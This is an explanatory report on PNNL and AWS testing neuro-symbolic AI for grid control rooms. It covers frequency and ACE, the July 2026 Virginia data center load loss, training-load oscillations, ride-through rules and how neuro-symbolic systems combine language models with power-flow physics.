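# PNNL and AWS's test of neuro-symbolic AI for data center loads on the power grid

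## What PNNL and AWS agreed to test

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is a US Department of Energy laboratory in Richland, Washington, that has long studied the power grid. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing company. On 27 July 2026, PNNL announced a partnership with AWS to test AI tools for the people who run the grid, using a simulated control room on the laboratory's campus (PNNL, 2026). The tools are "neuro-symbolic", meaning they combine a learned model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, with explicit rules, logic or equations. Part of PNNL's reasoning is that data centers can change their demand for electricity faster than a person can react.

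### What grid operators do

Grid operators work in control rooms, where they keep supply, demand and voltage within limits in real time. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports how Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute described the job at a 2026 engineering conference. He said operators interpret alarms, trends, weather and prices, use forecasts and simulations to decide what to do, and then switch equipment, tell generators how much to produce, and report. Much of this is anticipation, and *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) uses the question "What happens if something goes wrong?" to sum up the reliability part of the job.

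California's grid operator, which also coordinates reliability for much of the West, receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment. About 3,000 such outages are active at any time.

Operators watch frequency most closely. Large rotating machines still generate most of the electricity, and in North America they turn in step so that the current alternates 60 times a second, or at 60 hertz (Hz). The wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce what customers draw from moment to moment. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning machines lose energy to cover the shortfall and slow down, and frequency falls. When a large load (a facility that draws power, or the demand itself) disappears, the machines speed up and frequency rises. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so it shows whether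 supply and demand are balanced across the whole system. It normally stays within a few hundredths of a hertz of 60. Turbines can be damaged if it moves far from that value, and at about 59.5 Hz automatic relays in much of the United States start cutting off customers to stop the fall.

Voltage is more local than frequency. Each part of the network has a nominal voltage, and operators typically aim to stay within about 5 percent of it, which for a 230-kilovolt line means roughly 218 to 242 kilovolts. If voltage falls too far, motors stall and draw more current, which lowers the voltage further and can cause it to collapse across a whole area. Voltage that is too high damages insulation and equipment. Operators correct voltage by adjusting generators and transformers or by switching in devices that raise or lower it nearby. Losing a big load tends to raise both frequency across the grid and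 voltage near the site.

Grids are also divided among regions that trade power with one another, and each region has to know how much of an imbalance is its own. For this operators use area control error (ACE), a number in megawatts (MW). Leaving out small corrections, such as the one for metering errors, the formula is:

ACE = (A − S) − 10 × B × (F − F₀)

A is the net power flowing out of the region and S is the scheduled flow, both in MW. F is the measured frequency and F₀ is the scheduled frequency, normally 60 Hz. B, the frequency bias, is a negative number in MW per 0.1 Hz that describes how strongly the region's generators and loads respond when frequency changes. The factor of 10 converts B to MW per hertz. A positive ACE means the region is producing too much power.

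Suppose that data centers in one region suddenly stop drawing 300 MW and that frequency across the connected grid rises to 60.02 Hz. If B is −100, the region's own equipment automatically reduces its output by 20 MW, and the other 280 MW flows to neighboring regions. ACE is then 280 − 10 × (−100) × 0.02, or 300 MW, which equals the lost load. A neighboring region with the same B has lost no load, but its generators also reduce their output by 20 MW, so it exports 20 MW less than scheduled. Its ACE is −20 + 20, or zero. The frequency term is meant to make the region where the imbalance began responsible for correcting it.

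Control software uses ACE to adjust generators every few seconds, while the operator watches and steps in when that is not enough. ACE doesn't measure voltage or the condition of individual lines. A region can have an ACE of zero while one of its lines is overloaded, so ACE alone is an incomplete score for a tool.

### The announcement

PNNL describes the division of labor only loosely. Its grid experts will develop and evaluate AI systems "in collaboration with AWS" and run scenarios in the laboratory's control room. AWS will provide its neuro-symbolic tools and what PNNL calls a "secure, operations-grade hybrid-cloud" environment, which normally splits software between a customer's own machines and the provider's data centers. The laboratory will therefore help build the systems it evaluates, and PNNL has not described a separate team to evaluate them. AWS's parent, Amazon, also has a stake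 in the subject because it is one of the companies launching power-hungry data centers, as the local business publication TCAJOB noted in *PNNL, Amazon look at AI to solve grid challenges* (2026).

PNNL says the tools could help operators arrange power shutoffs during wildfires, when utilities deliberately turn off lines so that a damaged one does not start another fire. They could also help keep power flowing during a hurricane or protect the grid from a cyber or physical attack. The broader aims are to improve situational awareness, reduce the burden on operators, make the grid more resilient, and cope with supply and demand that vary faster than before. Todd Hay, a data and software engineering researcher at PNNL, emphasizes national security and wants planes to fly and ships to launch "regardless of whether there's a wildfire or an attack on the grid."

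The announcement discusses data centers under the last of those aims, as one concern among several. PNNL does not list a sudden change in data center load among its example emergencies, but it says that some large computing facilities need as much electricity as a small city and that data centers can create sharp changes in demand within tens of milliseconds. A single cycle of 60 Hz current lasts about 17 milliseconds, so such a change can happen within a few cycles. According to PNNL, the protection systems that keep the wider grid reliable were not designed for such changes from highly concentrated loads, and control room operators are not equipped to handle them either. Hay said that people cannot match "the sheer speed" of a data center.

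Hay sees in this a need for "automated tools and decision-support", which are two different things. An automated tool might act within milliseconds. Decision support, which Hay describes as sorting data so that a person can make an informed choice, takes at least seconds because someone has to read the advice and agree with it. It cannot stop a swing that is over in 50 milliseconds, but it may still be useful afterward, when frequency is off, voltages have shifted and more load may be about to drop or return. PNNL has not said whether the AWS tools are meant to act automatically or to advise people, although most of Hay's remarks point to advice.

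### Language models and their errors

PNNL started with a simpler idea than neuro-symbolic AI. In May 2025 it published a report on how grid operators might use large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Control rooms rely on procedures, logs and alarms, much of which is text that a language model can read and summarize quickly. But the model can also produce false statements worded as confidently as true ones.

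Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, developers show the model an enormous amount of writing and adjust it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. This directly trains the model to write fluently, but it trains the model to write truthfully only to the extent that true statements are also the likely ones.

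A model trained on many engineering documents will have learned that the sentence "The emergency rating of this line is" continues with a figure in MW or amperes, and roughly how large such figures are. Either 480 or 840 would fit the sentence. If the model has not reliably learned the right value and the value is not in its input, it will often supply a plausible number anyway. The prediction step does not check that number against the actual line.

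PNNL also argues that language models do not really "know" what a word means. Researchers disagree about that, but control room operators don't need to settle the question, because the models make errors either way. Developers now reduce these errors by adding training that rewards correct answers and by letting models look facts up, but some errors remain.

Some of the errors are specific to grid work. At the 2026 conference panel that Khuhro describes, PNNL's Alex Anderson reported that language models know a lot about power systems in general but have a weak grasp of engineers' formal models of them. They invent categories of data, and sometimes write a database query in the wrong language after a user has specified the right one. Anderson also warned that old or badly managed data leads to invalid answers. Training data can't include the state of the network a minute ago, so a model has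 to fetch it. If the model fetches last hour's readings, it can reason well and still give a wrong answer because the grid has since changed. Khuhro's company, OATI, sells AI software to grid operators and has an interest in showing that general-purpose chatbots fall short, but Anderson's examples are specific and come from a laboratory that builds such systems.

PNNL's proposed remedy is to combine pattern recognition with knowledge of the subject, which for the grid means physics. This can be done in several ways. AWS already sells a component of this general kind, which checks a model's answers against rules written in logic, but PNNL has not said whether the work includes it.

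### The simulated control room and the EVE program

The tests will take place in PNNL's Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, which predates the partnership by many years. The center has two working control rooms that researchers can set up to resemble those of real utilities. According to PNNL's *Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center*, the rooms cover the power system from power plants and transmission lines down to buildings and the loads inside them. Utilities, vendors, universities and government agencies use them for research and training.

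PNNL can run the two rooms separately or link them so that one crew's actions change what the other sees. This may be the most useful feature for a trial of AI advice. For example, one room could act as a transmission operator and the other as the reliability coordinator that oversees a wider area. Up to 14 people can work together during an exercise, in front of video walls 40 feet wide, while cameras and microphones record them unobtrusively. The center holds real and synthetic grid data on its own secure servers and can receive live feeds from utilities.

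According to PNNL, the staff also study how operators and software work together, and run immersive training scenarios that count toward operators' continuing education. PNNL's *Shaping the Future Electric Grid* also mentions exercises in responding to cyber and physical attacks. Some past and current projects match the emergencies in the July announcement fairly closely. One tool simulates the damage that natural disasters do to a grid, and a display now in development shows operators the effects of simulated intrusions. None of the center's listed research projects is about data center loads. PNNL could still simulate them, but it has more existing work to draw on for the wildfire, hurricane and attack scenarios.

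The AWS work is also part of a newer program, Enhanced Visibility and Event Response (EVE@PNNL), which PNNL launched on 7 May 2026 (PNNL, 2026). The program aims to develop real-time analytics, realistic simulations and new sensors for grid operators, and will be based first at the Operations Center. Bruce Walker, a PNNL advisor, named hostile states and the country's "lack of visibility into the underlying physics in the system" as two main challenges for the US grid. He wants EVE to be a test bed where operators can try new tools without real-world consequences, and hopes utilities will become more confident about using AI as a result.

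That hope is a reason to read the eventual results with some care. A program meant to raise confidence in AI can still include a hard test, but PNNL and AWS would need to decide in advance what result would lower confidence.

EVE is also meant to do more than advise people. PNNL's project page lists controls and protection schemes that adapt with the help of AI, including "autonomous reconfiguration and controlled islanding". Islanding means cutting a section off from the wider grid so that it can run by itself. PNNL also says there that the program will specifically target hostile acts such as cyber intrusion and the manipulation of communications. Hay's remarks in July were about supporting human decisions, and PNNL has not said whether the AWS tools will have any part in EVE's automatic controls. Giving them one would change the test a great deal, because a tool that opens and closes switches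 by itself can do harm before anyone has read its reasoning.

### The Genesis Mission and AWS's agreement with Brookhaven

PNNL places both EVE and the AWS partnership under the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up research with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. It spans the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Its stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to POWER Magazine's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*. For the grid, DOE's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets targets of making decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving cost and reliability by at least 10 percent. It lists test sites at DOE's Idaho laboratory and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, but does not mention PNNL's control rooms.

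PNNL is also contributing to another Genesis project that is easy to confuse with this one. In February, PNNL (2026) described a planned national AI platform, led by the National Laboratory of the Rockies, to support grid operators in real time. The developers will train the platform's model on control data, records of past grid emergencies and stress tests, and operators will then try it out. Marcelo Elizondo, one of PNNL's technical leads, gave an example of the time pressure operators face. When they review data for electricity markets, they can have as little as three hours to make an important decision. That is several hundred thousand times longer than the tens of milliseconds in the July announcement. "Real-time support for operators" evidently covers very different problems, and a tool that works well for one may be useless for another.

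AWS has a second grid agreement with an Energy Department laboratory. At the end of June 2026, Brookhaven Lab, on Long Island, announced that AWS would supply computing power and AI expertise for GridSearch, software that screens thousands of possible sites where a data center, power plant or factory could connect to the grid. Data centers figure more prominently there than in the PNNL announcement, but GridSearch is a planning tool. It is meant to show where a new facility would strain the network least, and its users have months or years before the facility starts running. PNNL's operators would be dealing with a facility that is already running and has just changed its demand, so good results from GridSearch would be little evidence of whether AI can help in a control room.

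### What PNNL and AWS have not made public

The July announcement names no AWS product and gives no budget, duration or results. It also does not specify how PNNL will measure success, whose grid data the tests will use, whether working utility operators will take part, or what the AI will be compared with. Without a comparison, good results from operators using the tool would be hard to interpret, since they might have done just as well without it.

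Early announcements often lack detail, and PNNL and AWS may still have a test plan. Brookhaven Lab was more specific when it later won a separate Genesis award to build an AI model of the grid. It gave the amount ($14.2 million), the duration (three years), a long list of partners that includes AWS, and a target of simulating a billion scenarios in 24 hours. The comparison is a little unfair to PNNL, because Brookhaven was describing a federal award with a fixed grant and PNNL may have no equivalent grant to report.

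The source of the funding is unclear. PNNL lists 48 Genesis projects it takes part in. A few concern the grid, but none of the 48 titles refers to the AWS partnership. AWS has offered up to $50 million in cloud credits for Genesis work between 2026 and 2028, and national laboratories are eligible, but neither PNNL nor AWS has publicly connected those credits to this project.

PNNL and AWS appear to have published no follow-up by early December 2026, more than four months after the announcement. PNNL says the Operations Center's regular work includes determining how to evaluate new technologies, so measures for this trial may be in preparation.

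## How fast data center loads change, and which changes an operator can act on

Five days before PNNL announced its test, about 3,800 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia left the grid in under two minutes. It was the largest event of its kind yet for PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and the wholesale power market in 13 states and the District of Columbia. The load was in the territory of Dominion Energy, one of PJM's utilities. The data centers switched away too fast for anyone to stop them, as Hay's remarks about speed would suggest, but the recovery took minutes and people did part of it.

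### The event of 22 July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled free of its fitting near a Dominion substation, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. This caused a fault, or short circuit, between two of the line's three phases. According to the preliminary findings in Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), the protection equipment worked as designed and cut off the fault within two or three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds).

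Most faults on overhead lines disappear once the current stops, so circuit breakers automatically reconnect the line to test whether the fault has cleared. This line was broken, so each attempt brought back the fault and caused another dip in voltage. Dominion logged the first fault and an immediate retry at 7:56:09, further retries at 7:56:25 and 7:56:30, and a loss of 2,970 MW at 7:56:33.

The data centers had switched to backup power. Large sites run their servers through uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which contain batteries and take over when the grid's voltage moves outside set limits. Backup generators start if the problem lasts. The servers can keep running throughout such a load transfer, but their demand disappears from the grid.

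Heavy power flows lower voltage along the lines, so utilities connect capacitor banks to raise it. When the load dropped, the capacitors were still connected, and voltage rose too far. That led more data centers to transfer, and Dominion logged a second loss of 1,099 MW at 7:57:40.

In the published figures, Dominion's two losses add up to 4,069 MW, but its total load fell by 3,869 MW and PJM's by 3,779 MW. Load returning between the two losses, or ordinary changes in demand, could explain the gap. The timing is harder to reconcile, because PJM's load had already fallen by the full 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's time for the second loss. Control systems collect readings at intervals, so some of the logged times may be late. A tool might therefore have had a minute, or only a few seconds, to warn operators of the second loss.

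Much of the surplus power flowed to PJM's neighbors, raising PJM's net exports from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds. ACE went from −246 MW to +3,928 MW within a minute. The extra exports account for about three-quarters of that change, and the frequency term in the ACE formula presumably accounts for most of the rest. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz.

PJM's control center ordered generators to reduce their output. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, sets a limit on ACE that tightens as frequency moves away from 60 Hz. A region may exceed this limit for up to 30 minutes, and PJM was back within it in nine minutes.

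Dominion's log shows three capacitor banks disconnecting between 7:57:40 and 7:58:14. Two reactors, which lower voltage, were connected by 7:59:55. Dominion says automatic overvoltage protection and operators corrected the voltage, but doesn't say which of them switched each device. The customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

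### Why data centers leave after a cleared fault

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that the data centers were "disconnecting too early" for a fault that had cleared normally. Their settings generally follow an industry curve for how long computer equipment can tolerate abnormal voltage. Cheerla and Yogarathnam's *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026) says planners who don't know a site's settings should assume that it will transfer to backup power if voltage falls below 70 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds. A breaker that clears a nearby fault in 33 to 50 milliseconds is working correctly but is too slow to prevent that transfer.

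Many sites also count voltage dips and transfer to backup power after a certain number within a set time. In February 2025, most of the load disconnected after the third dip. The July 2026 event looks similar, since Dominion logged four dips in the roughly 21 seconds before the first loss of load, but neither Dominion nor PJM has said that counting was the cause. A site in Ohio, however, did not reduce its load during four dips, because its controls counted them differently.

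Northern Virginia has had at least five large losses since 2024:

| Date | Load lost | When it returned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | After hours |
| 17 February 2025 | About 1,500 or 1,800 MW | No time reported |
| 3 May 2025 | About 540 MW | In 15 to 20 minutes |
| 19 June 2025 | About 1,300 MW | Much of it in under a minute |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 MW | Within 30 minutes |

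In the July 2024 event, repeated attempts to reconnect a line produced six faults in about 82 seconds. NERC slides by Bauer (2025) show that the lost load was spread over about 60 connection points, none of which lost more than 85 MW. Frequency reached 60.047 Hz, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to bring voltage down. Some data centers "lock out" after repeated disturbances, which may help explain why the load took hours to return.

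Sources differ on the February 2025 figure. PJM and a May 2025 slide from ERCOT (2025), the Texas grid operator, give about 1,500 MW. Cheerla and Yogarathnam give about 1,800 MW, citing a draft NERC white paper from 2026. The lower number may be an early estimate that people kept using, but none of these sources explains the difference.

Other regions have had smaller events. Faults in Ireland have caused the grid to lose up to 52 percent of its connected data center load. Texas has recorded 32 events of 100 MW or more since January 2023, but 28 involved cryptocurrency mines and none involved a conventional data center. Mining equipment has different protection settings, so the Texas events are weak evidence about conventional data centers.

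### How fast frequency moves

The energy stored in the grid's spinning machines grows with the square of their speed, so raising frequency by 1 percent takes about 2 percent more energy. That gives the initial rate of change when load is lost:

rate = f₀ × lost load / (2 × stored kinetic energy)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency in hertz. With load in MW and energy in megawatt-seconds (MW·s), the rate is in hertz per second. This rate applies only in the first moments, before generators respond.

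Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that data center events on Ireland's 50 Hz grid involved load losses of up to 387 MW and frequency changes of up to 0.26 Hz per second. If both maximums came from the same event, the grid's rotating machines stored 50 × 387 / (2 × 0.26), or about 37,000 MW·s, of kinetic energy at the time. If they came from different events, the machines stored less than that when frequency rose fastest. On a grid with 37,000 MW·s, the first loss in Virginia, 2,970 MW, would have raised frequency by about 2 Hz per second, twice the rate that Ireland's new rules require data centers to withstand.

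The eastern North American grid is far larger. PJM and Dominion's findings don't give its stored energy, so this example assumes a round 2 million MW·s. Losing 2,970 MW at once would then raise frequency by about 0.045 Hz per second, reaching the peak recorded in July in two seconds. That is too fast for a person to respond, but generators' automatic controls can. The grid's size explains why such a large loss of load moved frequency by less than a tenth of a hertz. Voltage was the more dangerous problem that morning because it caused further losses.

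### Repeated swings from AI training

Data centers can also disturb a healthy grid. To train a large AI model, thousands of processors work through a batch of data, pause to exchange results, and start again, so their power demand rises and falls together. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, contrast this with ordinary demand, which is smooth because millions of customers switch things on and off at different times.

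Data center loads can change very quickly. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows a power trace for a 40 MW cluster in which demand fell at up to 193.7 MW per second after a fault in the job. At that rate, the cluster would lose its entire load in about a fifth of a second. A modern 200 MW gas turbine may be able to change its output by only 0.5 MW per second.

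A processor can change its power use within microseconds, but its power supply holds the current drawn from the grid steady for one or two AC cycles. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that a whole facility therefore takes at least about 50 milliseconds to ramp up or down, which fits PNNL's description of changes within "tens of milliseconds".

Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, describe swings in power demand during AI training of tens of megawatts, repeating every 1 to 20 seconds. These swings matter most when they match a frequency at which the grid naturally oscillates. Each swing then reinforces the oscillation, which grows until damping limits it or equipment disconnects.

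Suppose a 100 MW site alternates between 50 and 100 MW once a second, spending half its time at each level. The swing contains a smooth 1 Hz wave with an amplitude of about 32 MW. Because the changes are abrupt, it also contains weaker waves at 3 Hz (about 11 MW), 5 Hz and so on. Any of these can match one of the grid's natural frequencies, so knowing how often a training job's load pattern repeats isn't enough to rule out resonance. In their analysis, location also matters, and the swings from two synchronized data centers can reinforce or partly cancel each other.

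Spreading data centers across many sites does not reliably reduce grid oscillations. Bashir and colleagues argue that load changes from independent jobs at different sites would partly cancel out. But *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) reports simulations in which dispersed sites sometimes made oscillations worse, because they could set off more of the grid's natural oscillations. Both can be right, since the canceling depends on the jobs being independent, and the worsening depends on where the sites are.

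Field measurements are scarcer than simulations, but Dominion has two useful cases. In one, a year of data from phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that report voltage and current many times a second, showed power swinging at about 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds. The swings came from a computing workload cycling up and down, though engineers had first taken them for a stability problem on the grid.

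The second case was an oscillation at about 14.7 Hz that came from an area with many data centers and lasted about two hours. The facility's owner confirmed that the input stage of its UPS equipment caused the oscillation, which is easy to mistake for another effect of AI training. Rescheduling computing jobs might therefore have had no effect.

No one can counter each swing of a 14.7 Hz oscillation, but two hours is long enough to find the source and make a change. *MegaWatt Mayhem* (Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes an oscillation on Dominion's network that followed a reduction in output at four hydroelectric units. Changing the setting of a STATCOM, an electronic device that supports voltage, mitigated the oscillation.

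Readings must be frequent enough to capture the load changes being studied. If a control room collected readings every four seconds, a swing that repeats every 2.5 seconds would look like one that repeats every 10 seconds. An AI tool working from those readings could give a sensible explanation of the false 10-second pattern. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) that reports 30 times a second can barely capture a 14.7 Hz oscillation, since its theoretical limit is 15 Hz.

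### Sorting the response by time

The July event and the training measurements suggest a rough division of labor. The boundaries overlap and would differ on a smaller grid.

| Time after the change | What is happening | What can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 seconds | Breakers clear a fault, a UPS takes over, or a training job changes its demand | Protective relays, UPS controls, and batteries or capacitors at the site |
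| 0.1 to 10 seconds | Frequency and voltage shift | Automatic controls on generators and voltage equipment |
| 10 seconds to 3 minutes | Breakers retry, more sites may leave, and ACE peaks | Software that adjusts generators, overvoltage protection, and operators' first actions |
| 3 to 30 minutes | Voltage and ACE return to their limits | Operators, with automatic control still running |
| 20 minutes to several hours | Load returns | Operators and data center staff |

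A tool that only advises people can't help in the first two rows. In the third, it might help if its advice is short and already prepared. It would be most useful later, or before anything has gone wrong.

### What an advisory tool could still do

A warning is most useful before a fault occurs. Dominion's Loudoun County data centers can draw up to about 4,250 MW and those in Prince William County up to about 2,190 MW, though not necessarily at the same time. A tool could continuously estimate how much of that load would disconnect if a particular line failed. Operators could then keep generators ready to reduce output, or adjust voltage equipment in advance.

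Estimates of how much load a data center will drop when voltage dips would be rough. One Dominion site dropped about a fifth of its load when voltage fell to 72 percent of normal for 67 milliseconds. In a later event it dropped all of its load, although voltage fell only to 75 percent, for 75 milliseconds. The slightly longer dip or a change in settings might explain the larger loss, but a warning based only on the depth of the dip would have predicted a larger loss in the first event. Load models, the equations that predict such responses, have had little testing against real events. A tool should therefore give operators a range that includes the worst case.

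If a data center's demand suddenly falls by 300 MW, it may have finished a computing job or switched to backup power. Cheerla and Yogarathnam warn that the two can look identical at the site's connection to the grid. The difference matters because a new job could start within seconds, while a site running on generators typically can't return to grid power for 20 to 30 minutes. To tell them apart, a tool could check for a recent voltage dip or similar drops at neighboring sites, but a direct status signal from the data center would be better than inference.

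**Redispatch** means changing which generators run and how much they produce. PJM had 21 minutes to spare under the ACE standard in July, so a tool could have done little to improve that result. Deciding what to do next may have been harder, because about 3,800 MW of load was likely to come back and a generator that shuts down completely can take hours to restart. A tool could suggest which generators to turn down and which to keep available, while checking that the changed power flows don't overload a line.

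Voltage control looks like the strongest case for an adviser. High voltage caused more load to disconnect in July, operators had several devices to choose from, and the switching went on for minutes. Software that calculates voltages from the physics of the network can also check a proposed switching action before anyone takes it. The advice has to account for the load's return, because a capacitor bank that is harmful while the load is disconnected may be needed when it comes back. But if the second loss did come seconds after the first, no advice given after the first could have prevented it.

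If 3,800 MW of data center load reconnected at once, the grid would suddenly be short of power and voltage would fall, the reverse of the July event. A tool could propose an order and pace for reconnection, but the operator would still need to reach the data centers' staff, who may have their own reasons to wait or hurry. In June 2025, much of the load returned in under a minute, which leaves little time to coordinate.

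### Ride-through rules

Sudden losses that happen because data centers leave the grid unnecessarily are largely a problem to fix at the data centers. A site that stays connected through a short voltage dip prevents the surplus, the high voltage and the second wave of losses. Better advice in the control room mostly helps operators deal with those effects after the load has dropped.

Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a site of about 200 MW in the western United States that stayed connected when voltage at its switchboard fell by half during a fault lasting 0.4 seconds, roughly eight times as long as each fault in Virginia. The site's current doubled because its equipment kept drawing the same power at half the voltage. Extra current can pull voltage down further, so staying connected can also harm the grid.

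Regulators have started to require ride-through, which means staying connected during such disturbances. The Texas utility commission approved its rule in July 2026, as Webb (2026) reported in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. The rule took effect on 1 August. Large computing sites must stay connected for 0.15 seconds when voltage is below 20 percent of normal, and for longer during milder dips, such as 0.5 seconds at 50 to 80 percent. After the voltage recovers, they must restore at least 90 percent of their demand within two seconds.

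Each fault in July lasted no more than 0.05 seconds, well inside those limits. But Cheerla and Yogarathnam list no provision in the Texas rule for repeated dips, which preceded most of the losses in February 2025. A proposal from the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in parts of the central United States, does cover them. It would forbid data centers from disconnecting because breakers had repeatedly tried to restore a line.

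There is still little experience with the Texas rule. Cooper (2026) writes in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to it were only about to start operating in November. Cooper runs ON.energy, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, and presents those sites as proof that firm rules need not slow development. Whether the rules protect the grid can't be confirmed until the sites experience real faults.

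Australia's rule took effect on 12 November 2026 and covers loads above 30 MW that connect through power electronics. During most voltage dips, a site's power may fall by no more than the same proportion as the voltage, so at 80 percent of normal voltage it must keep drawing at least 80 percent of its power. After disturbances of up to 0.24 seconds, the site must restore 90 percent of its demand within half a second.

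Most of the United States has no such requirement yet. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file standards for computing loads by the end of 2026, and NERC's board adopted the first ones on 26 October. They would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC filed its proposal with FERC in November, and PJM filed a separate one (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's standards are not yet enforceable.

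Those first standards also aren't expected to stop a repeat of July, because they don't set a minimum for ride-through. In the draft NERC (2026) released for comment, one standard covers grid connection, studies and modeling data, another covers operational data and communications, and a third covers protection and the recording of disturbances. PJM expects the ride-through minimums in 2027. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* says a draft NERC white paper recommends the Texas rule as the starting point for those minimums.

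### Batteries and power smoothing

Ride-through rules address data centers that disconnect from the grid during a fault. They don't stop a training job's demand from swinging when there is no fault. Managing those swings calls for storage, software changes or limits on them.

Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt power supply for a server rack, with a battery that absorbs sudden changes in power use. The battery charges when the processors stop drawing power, so demand on the grid falls gradually, and discharges when they start again, so demand rises gradually. The parts cost $3,500, and the system works without changes to the training software.

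The amount of energy involved is small. In the example, the filter limits changes in the 40 MW cluster's demand to 2 MW per second. If the whole cluster stopped at once, grid demand would take 20 seconds to fall to zero, and the batteries would have to absorb about 110 kilowatt-hours. Enough units for 40 MW would cost about $14 million at the prototype's price for parts, before installation or any savings from mass production. The 10-kilowatt unit worked in the laboratory, but that test falls far short of showing that thousands could run together in a data center.

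Storage can also be placed where the data center connects to the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulated a battery for the slower changes and a supercapacitor, which stores less energy but reacts faster, for the quick ones. The worst frequency swing at any generator fell from 15.1 to 1.3 thousandths of a hertz. The result is promising, but both the grid and the workloads were simulated.

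Utilities can limit a site's power swings and let the customer decide how to comply. Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, caps swings at 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz and at 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz. Dominion's 0.40 Hz cycling would fall in the first band and its 14.7 Hz oscillation in the second. Such a limit applies whether the swings come from a training job or a faulty UPS, while a rule about computing schedules would not cover the UPS.

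### What would be left for operators

Existing sites are the most immediate gap. David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, said that requirements need to be in place "before the load comes on the system", but thousands of megawatts are already connected in Northern Virginia. Sites can change their settings without new hardware, and Cheerla and Yogarathnam mention some that now count a dip only if it lasts more than six cycles and voltage falls below 85 percent. The July faults cleared in two or three cycles, so a site with those settings would not have counted them. The 3,800 MW loss suggests that many sites either had different settings or left the grid for another reason.

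Sites that comply with the rules may still disconnect during a severe disturbance. If a breaker sticks, backup protection has to clear the fault, and the voltage can stay low for longer than the rules require a site to tolerate. Operators would then have to handle an event like July's with less recent practice. A smoothing battery can also fail, and a software update can change how a UPS responds. Operators will need to know which sites are likely to stay connected, and the list may change from month to month.

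NERC's proposed standard on operational data and communications could help here more than a better model would. If a data center reported that it had switched to backup power and when it expected to return to the grid, operators and AI tools wouldn't have to infer either.

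## Choosing how to combine a language model with physics

If an operator asks which generators to turn down to relieve an overloaded line, a language model can write a fluent answer without calculating any power flows. The developers of a neuro-symbolic tool have to decide which component calculates the flows and what happens when the result contradicts the model's text. People use "neuro-symbolic" for several quite different designs, so the term doesn't specify either choice.

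### What neuro-symbolic AI means

Loosely defined, neuro-symbolic AI is any learned model joined to explicit rules or equations. The learned part, usually a neural network, can generalize from noisy or incomplete data but often can't show its reasoning, according to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). The symbolic part reasons soundly, but it fails easily when information is missing and can become too slow in complex settings.

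De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, offer a stricter, mathematical definition. They require a logic, which determines whether a statement holds in each possible state of the world, and a belief function, usually a neural network, which gives each state a weight. Neuro-symbolic inference then means computing:

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) × b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is the statement, ω is one possible state, l is zero for states that the logic rules out, and b is the learned weight. The integral adds the products of l and b over all states, with m determining how to count the states. If every fact is either true or false, the integral is an ordinary sum.

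Suppose a data center's demand has just fallen, and a neural network estimates an 80 percent chance that the site switched to backup power and, independently, a 50 percent chance that the voltage dipped just before. A written rule says the site switches only after a dip. The network's estimates imply a 40 percent chance that the site switched without a dip, which the rule forbids. Removing that case leaves 60 percent, of which 40 percentage points are for a switch after a dip, so the chance that the site switched becomes 40/60, or about 67 percent. Because this answer depends on the rule as well as the network's estimates, it will be wrong if the rule is wrong, perhaps because the site also switches for generator tests.

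A plain language model has no such separate rule. It may have learned from engineering text that sites usually switch after a dip, but nothing forces its output to match that pattern. Document retrieval searches manuals and adds relevant passages to the model's input. This makes a correct answer more likely, but the model can still contradict the passages because retrieval doesn't check its output. A conventional rule-based system behaves predictably because engineers write all its rules, but it learns nothing from data and can't interpret a log entry they didn't anticipate.

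### The equations a grid tool has to respect

Grid engineers call a point where lines, generators or loads connect a bus. At each bus, the power that enters the network has to equal the power that the lines carry away. For bus i, the AC power-flow equations are:

Pᵢ = Σₖ Vᵢ Vₖ [Gᵢₖ cos(θᵢ − θₖ) + Bᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ)]

Qᵢ = Σₖ Vᵢ Vₖ [Gᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ) − Bᵢₖ cos(θᵢ − θₖ)]

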